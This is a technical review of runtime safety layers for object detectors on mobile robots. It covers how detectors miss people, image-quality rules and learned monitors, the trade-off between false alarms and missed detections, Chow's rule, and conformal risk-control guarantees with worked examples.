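# Runtime safety layers for neural object detectors in mobile robots: hand-written rules, learned monitors and their cost

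## How a safety layer around an object detector works

Mobile robots that work near people often use an object detector to find them. This is a neural network that draws labelled boxes around the things it recognises in a camera image or a lidar scan (a cloud of laser distance measurements). A safety layer is a separate component with a monitor that checks, while the robot runs, whether the detector's result on the current frame can be trusted. If it cannot, the safety layer makes the robot slow down or stop. Engineers either write the monitor's tests by hand or train the monitor on examples of the detector's successes and failures.

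A field robot may drive towards a person while dried mud covers part of its camera lens. The frame arrives on time and the detector processes it without a fault, but it returns an empty list of boxes, as it would for an empty field. The planning software steers by these boxes, so it gets no signal to brake. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, call this a silent failure. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for lidar detectors, describes the same danger when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle and the detector otherwise seems to be working well.

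### From image to boxes

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces each object missed by two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, to the component responsible. Both detectors work in four steps. First, a network turns the image into features, which are grids of numbers that summarise what each region looks like. The detector then lays a dense grid of template boxes over these features and picks candidates that may contain an object. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Faster R-CNN keeps the 1,000 most promising, while RetinaNet passes on all 163,206. In the third step, one small network adjusts the edges of each candidate and another scores it for every class the detector knows, plus "background". Only candidates that score above a threshold become detections. Several detections usually cover the same object, so the last step, non-maximum suppression,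 keeps the one with the highest score and deletes any other that overlaps it heavily.

The standard measure of overlap between two boxes is intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A detection normally counts as finding an object if the class is right and this ratio is at least 0.5.

The detector can lose the person behind the mud at any step after the first. There may be no candidate box that fits the person, or the edge adjustment may pull a good candidate away. The classifier may assign the person to another class or to background. The detector may also produce a good box and then delete it because a badly placed neighbour scored higher. On COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the labelled objects and RetinaNet 32.7%, and the classifier was at fault in 77.5% and 94% of those misses. On a humanoid robot's images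 of books, bottles and cups at odd angles, the miss rates were higher (37.5% and 48.5%), mostly because the classifier chose the wrong class, an error that still leaves a box. On images from a robot fleet exploring underground, the miss rates were lower (17.2% and 16.5%, after training on the team's own pictures), but 82.8% and 94.6% of the misses occurred because the classifier labelled the object as background, which leaves no box.

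Newer detectors change some of the steps. By default, *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) outputs at most 300 detections without a duplicate-removal step, although a conventional path that includes one is still available. On the default path, a good box cannot be lost to suppression, but it can still score too low. Miller and colleagues did not establish how misses divide among causes in designs unlike the two they studied.

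Most of these failures look alike in the detector's output, and a check that reads only the boxes may have nothing to examine. The detector's internal scores sometimes provide more information. Whenever Faster R-CNN mistook an object for background, its candidate stage had already rated the region as a likely object. Miller and colleagues suggest that a warning system could look for regions with a high candidate score but no final box.

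### Four places to check

The surveys *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sort monitors by whether they use the detector's input, its internal activations or its output. Monitors can also compare the detector with a second sensor or model, and many combine several of these approaches.

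The input image is the simplest thing to test. Ingibergsson, Kraft and Schultz (2017), in *Explicit Image Quality Detection Rules for Functional Safety in Computer Vision*, wrote a set of such tests for agricultural robots. One calculates the fraction of the image's histogram bins that hold more than 100 pixels, to detect frames that are too dark or too bright. Another detects blur by filtering out everything but fine detail and comparing the signal energy before and after, since little remains of a blurred image. A third looks for thick mud by finding the largest connected patch of nearly black or nearly white pixels, and a fourth checks for movement between frames to catch a camera that keeps sending the same picture. In more recent work on farm machinery, the monitor in *Image quality safety model* estimates how confidently a camera can support a particular detection task and triggers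 a response below a set level. *Monitoring runtime input data distribution* (2025) presents this monitor as a safeguard for when a detector misses obstacles in bad weather.

None of these tests involves the detector, so they can miss its errors and flag frames it handles correctly. The detector can mistake a crouching worker for background in a sharp, well-lit frame, and it may work normally in a slightly foggy one. Ferreira and colleagues make the more general point that the familiarity of an input does not reliably indicate whether it is safe.

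Activations, the numbers that a network's layers compute on the way from image to boxes, exist even when no box comes out. *TRIM* feeds compact statistics of them, over a sequence of lidar scans, to a model that predicts current or imminent misses. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the activations of the detector YOLOv8 with a description of the same image from a second network, the general-purpose vision model DINO. A trained module turns both into vectors, and a wide angle between them raises an alarm. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for runway detection on aircraft that checks whether the activations belonging to each reported box lie in the region that correct detections occupied in training. When the detector reports no boxes, such a monitor has no vector to test unless its designer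 adds a rule for that case.

Checks on the output boxes test whether they are plausible. In a driving simulation, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, flagged boxes that appeared suddenly in front of the car, since these may be false detections. To catch missed objects, Rahman and colleagues describe following each object from frame to frame and treating a track that breaks off as a sign of a possible miss. This works only if the detector found the object earlier, so it can't catch a person whom mud hid from the start.

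The monitor can also check the detector against a second source. With two cameras side by side, it can project each box from one view into the other and look for a matching box. A laser scanner allows a cruder but sturdier check. Ferreira and colleagues explain that an industrial mobile platform can compare its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle of any kind, without having to recognise people. This check is inadequate when the kind of obstacle matters. A laser alone cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stops for everything it senses is of little use. On a farm, tall crop could trigger the same rule. Dario and colleagues add that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks, so the second source is often another network, which makes errors of its own.

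### Hand-written, learned and mixed layers

A hand-written rule is an explicit test with a threshold, in a form that a person chose and can read. For example, a rule might raise an alarm if too few histogram bins are filled. The threshold may come from data. The input monitor of Dario and colleagues measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these lies in the extreme tail (1%, for instance) of the training set's values. They count such methods as data-driven, but this report classes the four tests as hand-written rules with fitted thresholds because anyone can follow each test.

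A learned monitor learns from examples which frames are unsafe, without criteria written by a person. Zimmermann and colleagues ran YOLOv8 on tens of thousands of photographs of people, labelled each photograph "unsafe" if the detector missed at least one person and "safe" otherwise, and trained their module to predict the label. Rahman and colleagues call monitors that learn from examples of success and failure "explicit", but Ingibergsson and colleagues use that word for hand-written rules.

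A safety layer can also combine the two approaches by feeding the results of hand-written tests into a trained model. *Increasing Safety by Combining Multiple Declarative Rules in Robotic Perception Systems* (Ingibergsson, Kraft and Schultz, 2019) compares ways of merging several image rules into one verdict. A decision tree can merge them by learning from labelled images which rule to apply first, at what threshold, and which to apply next depending on the result. Although the tree is trained, a reviewer can draw it on paper and trace any image through it.

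The reviewer matters because of functional safety, the engineering practice behind certified machinery, which starts with a documented analysis of hazards. Each hazard leads to a safety goal, and each goal leads to software functions that enforce or monitor it. In an example from Ingibergsson and colleagues, the robot must detect humans, but an overexposed image may cause it to miss one. The goal is therefore usable exposure, and the function is a test on the image's histogram. A certifier can read that function and check it against the hazard, but cannot do the same with the weights of a neural network. Dario and colleagues also see the possibility of verification and certification as an advantage of rule-based monitors, and Ferreira and colleagues name simplicity as a key trait of safety monitors in general. However, a code review can establish that a rule measures exposure correctly, but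 not that the detector finds people whenever the exposure is good. Ferreira and colleagues regard the step from "must not collide with a human" to a condition on raw pixels as the hard part, and Ingibergsson and colleagues present the certification benefit only as a hypothesis.

### One frame, from camera to safe state

The muddy frame goes through the input tests first, an order Dario and colleagues recommend because these tests do not need the detector to have run. If the mud is thick, the dark patch exceeds the test's threshold and the monitor raises an alarm immediately. If the mud is only a smear, the frame may pass. The detector then runs and returns no box, and a second monitor checks its activations. An alarm from either monitor goes to the robot's controller, which puts the robot into a safe state, the condition it falls back to when its perception cannot be relied on.

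For a slow ground robot, the safe state is usually standing still or creeping. The rules of Ingibergsson and colleagues grade an image as good, warning or bad, so the robot can slow down on a warning and stop only when the image is bad. Rahman and colleagues also mention handing control to a less capable but safer system or to a human operator. Some machines have no harmless fallback. In a drone's emergency landing, which Guerin and colleagues also examined, a monitor that rejects a good landing site can add to the danger because there may be no other site within reach.

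An alarm also has to come in time. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres during a half-second delay, before the brakes begin to act. Zimmermann and colleagues run a second large network beside the detector. They acknowledge significant overhead and suggest running the check only every few frames, which saves computation but lets the robot travel further before an alarm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore asks designers to specify, for every condition they monitor, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who may resolve the event. It also asks what happens when the monitor itself fails, for instance through stale data or a wrong threshold.

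### Counting right and wrong alarms

On every frame the detector is either right or wrong, and the monitor either raises an alarm or stays silent.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Detector failed | True alarm: the robot stops for a reason | Missed alarm: the robot drives on with a false picture |
| Detector was right | False alarm: the robot stops for nothing | Correct pass: the robot keeps working |

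Missed alarms make the robot less safe, and false alarms interrupt its useful work. Guerin and colleagues formally measure these effects as hazard and availability. The usual statistics need only the counts of correct alarms, missed alarms, false alarms and good frames with no alarm. Suppose a robot records 1,000 frames and the detector fails on 50 of them. The monitor raises an alarm on 40 of those 50, and also on 95 of the 950 good frames.

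| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | True alarms divided by all detector failures | 40 / 50 = 80% |
| Precision | True alarms divided by all alarms | 40 / 135 = 30% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.43 |
| False-alarm rate | False alarms divided by all good frames | 95 / 950 = 10% |

The monitor lets 865 frames through, and the detector fails on 10 of those, or 1.2%, compared with 5% of all frames without the layer. Whether the 95 false alarms are tolerable depends on how they are spread over time, which the table does not show. At ten frames per second, the recording lasts 100 seconds. If the false alarms come in one burst, the robot stands still for about ten seconds. If they are spread evenly, it would hardly be able to move.

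Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold risks more false alarms, and raising it risks more missed failures (*Physical AI*, 2026). Zimmermann and colleagues choose the threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate on validation images and then keep it fixed. To judge a monitor across all thresholds, researchers plot recall against the false-alarm rate and report the area under the curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good frame, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

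AUROC can make a monitor look better than it is when failures are rare. If the detector in the example failed on only 10 frames in 1,000, a monitor with the same 80% recall and 10% false-alarm rate would raise 8 true alarms and 99 false ones. Its AUROC would not change, but its precision would fall from 30% to about 7%. Ingibergsson and colleagues prefer precision-recall curves because their good and bad images are unequal in number.

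The papers also use the same terms differently. Miller and colleagues use "false negative" for an object that the detector missed. Dario and colleagues do too, but they also use the term, with a superscript, for a bad frame on which their monitor raised no alarm. In the rules of Ingibergsson and colleagues, the positive class is a usable image, so a false negative is a usable image that the rule rejected, which is a false alarm. The meaning of "recall" also varies. Zimmermann and colleagues use "person recall" for the share of people the detector finds in the frames that the monitor accepts.

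Whether an alarm is true or false depends on how a detector failure is defined. Dario and colleagues count a frame as failed if the detector misses an object or reports one that is not there, while Zimmermann and colleagues count it as failed only if the detector misses a person. If the detector reports a nonexistent object but misses no person, an alarm is therefore true by the first definition and false by the second. On a moving robot, the absence of an accident does not show that an alarm was false, because stopping may have prevented one. *Physical AI* therefore requires independent labels before anyone calls an alarm false.

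## What theory says about trading stops for missed objects

A monitor's threshold trades missed alarms against false ones, and engineers studied this trade-off long before neural object detectors existed. Chow (1957) looked for the optimal system for reading printed characters, and gave separate weights to correct readings, wrong readings and refusals to read. A safety layer makes the same kind of choice on every frame, but it stops the robot where Chow's system would refuse to read a character.

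### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose that a stop costs c_s in lost work and that a miss without an alarm costs c_m. Most unflagged misses hurt nobody, so c_m is an average: the cost of an accident multiplied by the chance that such a miss leads to one. Suppose also that stopping always prevents the harm. If p is the probability that the detector has missed someone in the current frame, driving on costs p × c_m on average, while stopping costs c_s whatever the frame contains. The monitor should raise an alarm when stopping is cheaper, which means when

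p > c_s / c_m

If a stop costs 1 euro and an unflagged miss costs 200, the rule stops the robot whenever the risk of a miss exceeds 0.5%. The average frame in the earlier example has a risk of 5%, so without a monitor the robot would never move. The monitor lets it move by identifying frames whose risk is at most a tenth of the average.

If only false alarms have a cost and justified stops have none, the limit shifts slightly to c_s / (c_s + c_m), or 0.498% in the example. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, apply this version to individual boxes from a car's camera. They keep a doubtful box if its probability of being a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. They also calculate that the threshold with the best F1 score, a common choice when tuning detectors, corresponds to a λ of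 about 1.8, so an engineer who picks it treats one missed road user as no worse than two false alarms.

The general form of the alarm rule is called Chow's rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states it for any classifier that may decline to answer. The classifier should decline when the expected loss on the current input exceeds the loss from declining. For a safety layer, that expected loss on the input is p × c_m.

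To apply the rule, a monitor only has to place p on the correct side of the limit, not estimate it exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a similar example with two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2, where the machine should answer whenever one class has a probability above 0.8, whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. With a limit of 0.5%, however, the monitor has to tell a frame with a risk of 0.3% from one with 0.7%, and an engineer needs many hundreds of similar frames to see that difference in the data.

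Errors in the estimated probabilities move the robot away from the best trade between stops and missed objects. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when there are such errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Taylor and colleagues found such errors when the weather changed. Their estimates were off by an average of only 0.11 percentage points on ordinary driving images, but in fog, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% threshold were real objects. A rule meant to accept ten false alarms per avoided miss therefore discarded boxes it should have kept. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather did not lower the total cost, which stayed between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold.

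### Limits in place of costs

Few operators could defend a price for an injury, and Franc and colleagues add that the two costs may be in different physical units. A designer can set a limit instead. They can cap the rate of misses among the frames the monitor accepts and then maximise coverage, the share of frames it accepts. Or they can set a minimum coverage and let through as few misses as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems, like the cost rule, are solved by accepting frames whose risk lies below a single threshold and rejecting those above it. A monitor that ranks frames well by risk therefore suits all three formulations.

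The two rules still set different thresholds. If 900 frames each carry a 0.5% risk of a missed person and 100 frames each carry a 5% risk, the average risk is 0.95%, so a monitor with a 1% cap on average risk may accept all 1,000. The cost rule with a limit of 1% would stop the robot on each of the 100 riskier frames.

In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein cap the rate of wrongly approved manoeuvres by automated cars at a level that society accepts, and then make the manoeuvre available as often as possible. They expect the accepted level to be orders of magnitude below the error rate of any learned perception system. Part of that gap closes because many perception errors don't change the car's decision. For example, a car that detects only two of three pedestrians on a crossing still brakes. For a safety layer, p should therefore be the probability of a miss that changes what the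 robot does. This probability is lower than the plain miss rate, but labelling such misses requires knowing the robot's path as well as the image.

A risk-coverage curve shows all the available trades between risk and coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines it with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk, the average loss among accepted inputs, on the vertical axis. With a useful monitor, risk falls as coverage shrinks from 100%, and a designer can read off how much coverage the robot gives up for each reduction in risk.

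Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which Franc and colleagues interpret as the expected selective risk if someone picked the coverage at random. Operators don't pick coverage at random, and the area includes settings at which the robot would stand still for nine frames in ten. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) found that the area also gives too much weight to failures that received high confidence. They replaced the selective risk with the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, this changed the ranking on five of them.

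### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Coverage counts frames, whereas an operator cares about accidents and finished work. Guerin and colleagues therefore begin with two scores for what follows a detector's output. The safety return adds up how safe the robot's situation is from that moment until the end of the run, and the mission return adds up its progress with the job. Three averages over all situations follow:

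- Safety gain is the safety return with the monitor minus the safety return of the detector alone.
- Residual hazard is the safety return of a perfect detector minus the safety return with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the mission return of the detector alone minus the mission return with the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the safety return of a perfect detector minus that of the actual detector, because the term for the monitored system cancels. For a given detector, set of situations and definition of the return, every monitor thus divides the same total hazard into a part it removes and a part it leaves. Only a better detector can shrink the total. An image-classification test by Guerin and colleagues is consistent with this. Of two monitors on the same network, one had a gain of 0.184 and a residual hazard of 0.140, and the other had 0.074 and 0.251. The sums,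 0.324 and 0.325, are equal up to rounding.

The three measures are easy to compute for the 1,000 frames of the earlier example. The safety return is 0 if the detector missed someone and the monitor raised no alarm, and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the monitor raised a false alarm, and 1 otherwise. These are the simplest returns that Guerin and colleagues use, and they treat every frame as a separate event. The lenient threshold is the one from the example, and the strict threshold catches 48 of the 50 misses but raises 380 false alarms.

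| | No safety layer | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses caught | 0 | 40 | 48 |
| False alarms | 0 | 95 | 380 |
| Trusted frames | 1,000 | 865 | 572 |
| Misses in trusted frames | 50 (5%) | 10 (1.2%) | 2 (0.35%) |
| Safety gain | 0 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| Residual hazard | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Availability cost | 0 | 0.095 | 0.380 |

At the lenient threshold, the average safety return is 0.990, compared with 0.950 for the detector alone and 1 for a perfect detector. Gain and residual hazard add up to 0.050 in every column. If justified stops also count as lost work, the availability cost rises to 0.135 and 0.428, and coverage equals 1 minus that cost. Uptime cost is a similar measure that counts only fully usable images.

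Moving from the lenient to the strict threshold catches 8 more misses and adds 293 stops, counting justified ones. The move is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 37 times as bad as a stop (293 / 8). Between about 3.4 and 37 times, the lenient threshold is better, and below 3.4 the robot would do better without a safety layer. Once a miss is more than 286 times as bad as a stop, the 0.35% risk in the strict threshold's trusted frames exceeds c_s / c_m, and standing still is better than driving at either threshold. An operator who values safety that highly needs a better monitor or a better detector.

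### A threshold with a guarantee

The counts in the table come from frames whose labels are known, but an operator wants a guarantee about the next frame. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that provides one without assuming anything about how the detector or the monitor works. Applied to a safety layer, the method has four steps.

1. Collect n labelled frames that played no part in training the detector or the monitor. This is the calibration set.
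2. Define a loss for each frame at each threshold. Here it is 1 if the detector missed someone and the monitor stayed silent, and 0 otherwise. As the threshold becomes stricter, the loss on a frame can fall but never rise.
3. Add up the losses at each threshold, add the largest loss that the next frame could have, and divide by n + 1.
4. Run the monitor at the most lenient threshold for which the result does not exceed the target α.

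With a largest possible loss of B, the condition in the last two steps is

(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and B is 1 for the loss above. The argument behind it rests on exchangeability, which means that the order of the n calibration frames and the new frame carries no information. The new frame is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss equals the average over all of them. Nobody knows its actual loss in advance, so the formula fills in the worst value. This can only make the chosen threshold stricter than necessary, and a stricter threshold never raises the loss.

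The expected loss on the new frame is guaranteed to be at most α. For losses that vary smoothly enough, Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), so it stays close to α.

If the 1,000 frames in the example were a calibration set, the lenient threshold would narrowly fail a 1% target, because (10 + 1) / 1,001 is about 1.1%. The strict threshold would meet a 0.3% target.

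The added 1 also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. Even if the monitor catches every miss in it, the formula gives 1/(n + 1), so n has to be at least 1/α − 1. A target of 1% needs at least 99 examples, and a target of 0.01% needs at least 9,999. If the monitor fails to catch ten misses, the 0.01% target needs at least 109,999. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) states the minimum as a condition of the theorem. With fewer examples, the original method uses its strictest setting, which preserves the guarantee but would make this robot stop on every frame.

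*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that "expected" means averaged over possible calibration sets as well as new frames. A team uses only one calibration set, so its true rate can exceed the target. Suppose the set has 99 frames, the target is 1%, and the monitor's scores have no ties. The chosen threshold then lets through none of the misses in the set. But its true rate exceeds 1% if the set contains none of the 1% of frames with the misses hardest for the monitor to catch, which has a probability of 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. Larger sets reduce this variation. In a tumour-marking task with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured an average loss of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points.

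### The rate over all frames and the rate among trusted frames

The loss in these steps is the share of all frames that have a missed object and are still accepted. At the lenient threshold this is 1.0%, while the share of accepted frames with a missed object is 1.2%. Traub and colleagues call the first rate generalized risk, to distinguish it from the second, selective risk.

Tightening the threshold never raises the rate of accepted misses over all frames, because an additional alarm cannot create an accepted miss. It can, however, raise the rate among trusted frames. If a slightly stricter setting adds 100 alarms, all on good frames, the 10 misses remain while the number of trusted frames falls to 765, so the rate rises from 1.2% to 1.3%.

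A robot that halts on 99% of frames and fails on every remaining one has a failure rate of 1% over all frames but 100% over trusted frames, those on which it keeps moving. A person who meets the robot while it is moving faces the second rate. An engineer who reports a conformal guarantee should therefore say which rate it covers. Standard conformal risk control covers only the rate over all frames. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can rise as the threshold tightens, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

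*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) offers a remedy that changes the loss to 1 for an accepted error, 0 for an accepted correct answer, and α for a rejected input. If the average of this loss is at most α, so is the error rate among accepted inputs. The old proof fails because tightening the threshold can now raise the loss on an input from 0 to α. The new proof relies on stability, meaning how much the loss changes when one example is removed from the calibration set. Angelopoulos estimates this amount by resampling and subtracts it from the target average loss. With 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a target accuracy of 90% among accepted images, a correction of 0.6 percentage points raised the accuracy from just below the target to slightly above it.

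A correction of that size would use up more than half of a 1% budget, although more calibration data should reduce it. No proof yet covers the resampling estimate itself.

An older repair replaces each loss with its worst value at any stricter threshold, so the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) contrasts this with smoothing the average loss, which is less cautious, but its guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. The worst-value repair fails for the rate among trusted frames. At the strictest setting, the monitor rejects everything and every loss equals α, so no repaired loss is ever below α. Once the formula adds its extra 1, no threshold can pass, and the robot never moves.

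Other recent methods tune two thresholds together. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025), one threshold determines which inputs to accept, and the other determines how large a set of possible answers to give for each accepted input. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also assigns a known penalty to every refusal and a value to every accepted case, so the method accounts for the downside of stopping as well as limiting risk.

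### Conformal methods for object detectors

Much of the conformal work on object detection adds a safety margin around boxes the detector has already found. This margin does not protect a person the detector missed. A guarantee covers missed objects when it governs the choice of confidence threshold, the minimum score a candidate needs to count as a detection.

Andéol and colleagues calibrate the confidence threshold first, then the size of the boxes and the list of possible classes. Their guarantee applies to the average loss over images. An image in which the detector finds nine of ten people contributes a loss of 0.1, while an image in which it misses the only person contributes 1. Two of their losses for the confidence threshold compare only the number of boxes with the number of objects, so a box on a tree can make up for a missing box on a pedestrian. With a 2% limit on such a loss,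 the detector YOLOv8x kept 11.7 boxes per image on COCO, and the average shortfall in the number of boxes was 1.9%.

Taylor and colleagues used a stricter loss, which requires a box to match the object's position and class, and measured how many false boxes this produced. They tested it on photographs of traffic and allowed up to 20% of objects to be missed.

| Test images | How the threshold was calibrated | Missed objects | False boxes per image |
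|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, rain, sand and snow | Separately for each condition | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| Fog only | One threshold for all conditions | 25.1% | Not given |
| Night | On clear days | 28–36% | Not given |
| Night | Separately for each night condition | Within 20% | 43–117 |

A budget that lets the detector miss one object in five is far too loose for a robot among people, yet meeting it at night produced up to 117 false boxes per image. A robot that brakes for every box would make little progress. No confidence threshold can bring the miss rate below 11% to 18%, because that share of the objects never produced a matching box at any score.

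A monitor that judges whole frames does not have this floor, since it can always stop the robot and bring the loss to zero, but stopping more often lowers its coverage. The nearest published counterpart is *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), which controls the miss rate of a whole-image alarm on top of a camera-based detector. It also cites work by Luo and colleagues, who tuned robot warning systems to a provable rate of missed warnings. This kind of guarantee covers the share of dangerous cases that raise no alarm, so only dangerous cases count towards the calibration set. To promise that a monitor catches 99% of detector failures, a team needs at least 99 failures. If the detector fails on 5% of frames, that means labelling about 2,000 frames.

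The number of false alarms that comes with a guarantee depends on how well the scores separate good cases from bad ones, and training can improve this separation. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) builds the calibration step into the training of a tumour-marking network. This reduced the false-positive rate by 23–42% on average at the same targets for missed tumour pixels.

### Where a robot breaks the assumptions

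At ten frames per second, a robot records the 9,999 frames needed for a target of 0.01% in less than 17 minutes, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If each encounter with a person lasts five seconds, those 17 minutes contain at most 200 encounters. Recording 9,999 separate encounters would take almost 14 hours with people in view. Shuffling the frames before dividing them into calibration and test sets hides the problem, because the calibration set then contains near-copies of the test frames. Taylor and colleagues therefore kept groups of near-duplicates on the same side of the split. They point out that even then, a frame from the robot's next minute is not a random draw from a mixed collection, because weather lasts for minutes.

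Because frames are linked, the same guarantee can also cover different levels of risk. At ten frames per second, a rate of 0.01% amounts to 3.6 accepted misses an hour. If these are spread out as single frames, they may do no harm, because the detector finds the person again a tenth of a second later. If they come in a row during one encounter, the robot keeps driving without detecting the person for about a third of a second.

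Moving the robot to another site weakens the guarantee by an amount that depends on how different the images are. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound this weakening with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources of data give to the same event. Their general bound adds this distance once for every calibration example. If all the calibration frames come from one site and only the new frame comes from another, the distance needs to be added only once. A distance of 5% then raises a guaranteed limit of 1% to 6%. The distance is unknown for a site the robot has not yet entered. If a team knows how much more or less often each kind of image occurs at the new site, it can weight the calibration frames to match and keep the guarantee.

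A change in the mix of conditions can push the error rate above its target, even if no new condition appears. Suppose that accepted misses occur on 0.5% of frames by day and 5% at night. With one night frame in ten, the average is 0.95%, and with three in ten it is 1.85%. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) connects such averages with certification practice by equating an error rate weighted by how often each input occurs with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety. Such a figure applies only to the pattern of use it was calculated for. Calibrating day and night separately solves this case, but each condition then needs its own minimum number of examples, and the robot must recognise which condition it is in. The camera-based weather estimators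 that Taylor and colleagues tried could not single out fog.

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over scenes. If one frame in a hundred shows a worker crouching beside a pallet, and the detector and monitor fail on all of those frames and no others, the system still meets a 1% target. Andéol and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each image is impossible without further assumptions. A team can calibrate separately on crouching workers, but it can't do the same for scenes it hasn't thought of.

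Finally, both the cost rule and the guarantee treat stopping as safe. If halting in front of a forklift causes harm worth c_h on average, the monitor should raise an alarm only when p × c_m exceeds c_s + c_h. Guerin and colleagues criticise the usual measures of selective prediction for leaving out such harm, and in their drone-landing case a wrong alarm could make the safety gain negative. Conformal risk control in its basic form cannot accommodate this harm either, because the loss has to be below the target at the strictest setting. If stopping is dangerous on 2% of frames, a robot that always stops cannot meet a target of 1%. The loss should include that danger, but it may then rise as the threshold tightens, and the standard proof no longer applies.

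## Tests of hand-written rules on recorded images

The better a monitor separates good frames from bad ones, the more safety a robot gains per stop. Engineers can measure how well a rule does this on recorded images before it controls a machine. Ingibergsson and colleagues tested six image-quality rules on 406 pictures of crops and soil, taken by a camera at the front of an agricultural machine. They compared the rules' results with people's opinions of each picture and did not run a detector.

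### Six rules for a farm camera

Each rule reduces an image to one number. Three of the rules use the image's histogram, which counts the pixels in each brightness bin. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). In the table, nᵢ is the number of pixels in bin i and N is the number in the whole image.

| Rule | Formula | Example of a target fault |
|---|---|---|
| Filled bins | Bins with nᵢ > 100, divided by all bins | Wrong exposure |
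| Bin distribution | (max nᵢ − min nⱼ) / N, counting only bins with more than 100 pixels | Covered lens |
| Largest bin | max nᵢ / N | Wrong exposure |
| High-frequency energy | Signal energy after a high-pass filter, divided by the energy before | Blur |
| Largest patch | Area of the largest connected patch of pixels below 10, or above 245 | Covered lens (dark patch), glare (bright patch) |
| Optical flow | Image areas with movement above 0.2, divided by all areas | Frozen image |

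A normal picture of a field contains many shades, so no single histogram bin dominates. Thick mud or glare concentrates the pixels in a few bins at one end. The optical-flow rule gives the same reading for a frozen camera and a parked robot, so a designer would have to combine it with the wheel speed.

The set grew out of a simpler one in *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft, 2016), which required at least a tenth of the histogram bins to be filled and a minimum difference between the fullest and emptiest bins. Another rule required a stereo camera to reconstruct more than 900 points where a white board with a black cross had been placed in its view. These checks caught a fully covered lens and an overexposed image, but they passed two images taken through partly covered lenses. The clean part of such an image still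 fills many bins, and the camera can still reconstruct enough points on the board if the dirt doesn't cover it.

### Bad, warning and good

Ingibergsson and colleagues gave each rule two thresholds to grade an image as bad (stop), warning (slow down) or good. For the largest-bin rule, they found the best pair by testing many combinations against people's ratings of sharpness. An image is bad if its fullest bin holds more than 51.06% of its pixels, and good if that bin holds less than 10.76%. At 752 by 480 pixels, the smaller of the two image sizes in the set, these limits are about 184,300 and 38,800 pixels.

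If mud covers 60% of the lens and all of it appears in the same dark shade, the fullest bin holds at least 60% of the pixels and the robot stops. If the mud covers 30%, the rule gives a warning. But if a thinner smear covers 60% of the lens and its pixels are spread evenly across eight bins, each bin holds about 7.5% of the image's pixels, and the rule rates the image as good.

To get labels, the team graded every image by hand, using ten grades for coverage, five each for sharpness and usability, three for exposure and two for movement. Two people may well disagree about whether an image belongs in grade 3 or 4, so the team introduced "soft boundaries", meaning that an error doesn't count if the image's grade lies next to the border between two classes.

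In their example for coverage, grades 1 to 3 count as bad, 4 to 7 as warning and 8 to 10 as good. The evaluation counts a rule as correct if it gives a warning for an image of grade 3 or calls an image of grade 4 bad, but a warning for an image of grade 1 is still an error. This tolerance is reasonable on a ten-step scale, but on a short scale the grades it covers make up much or all of the data.

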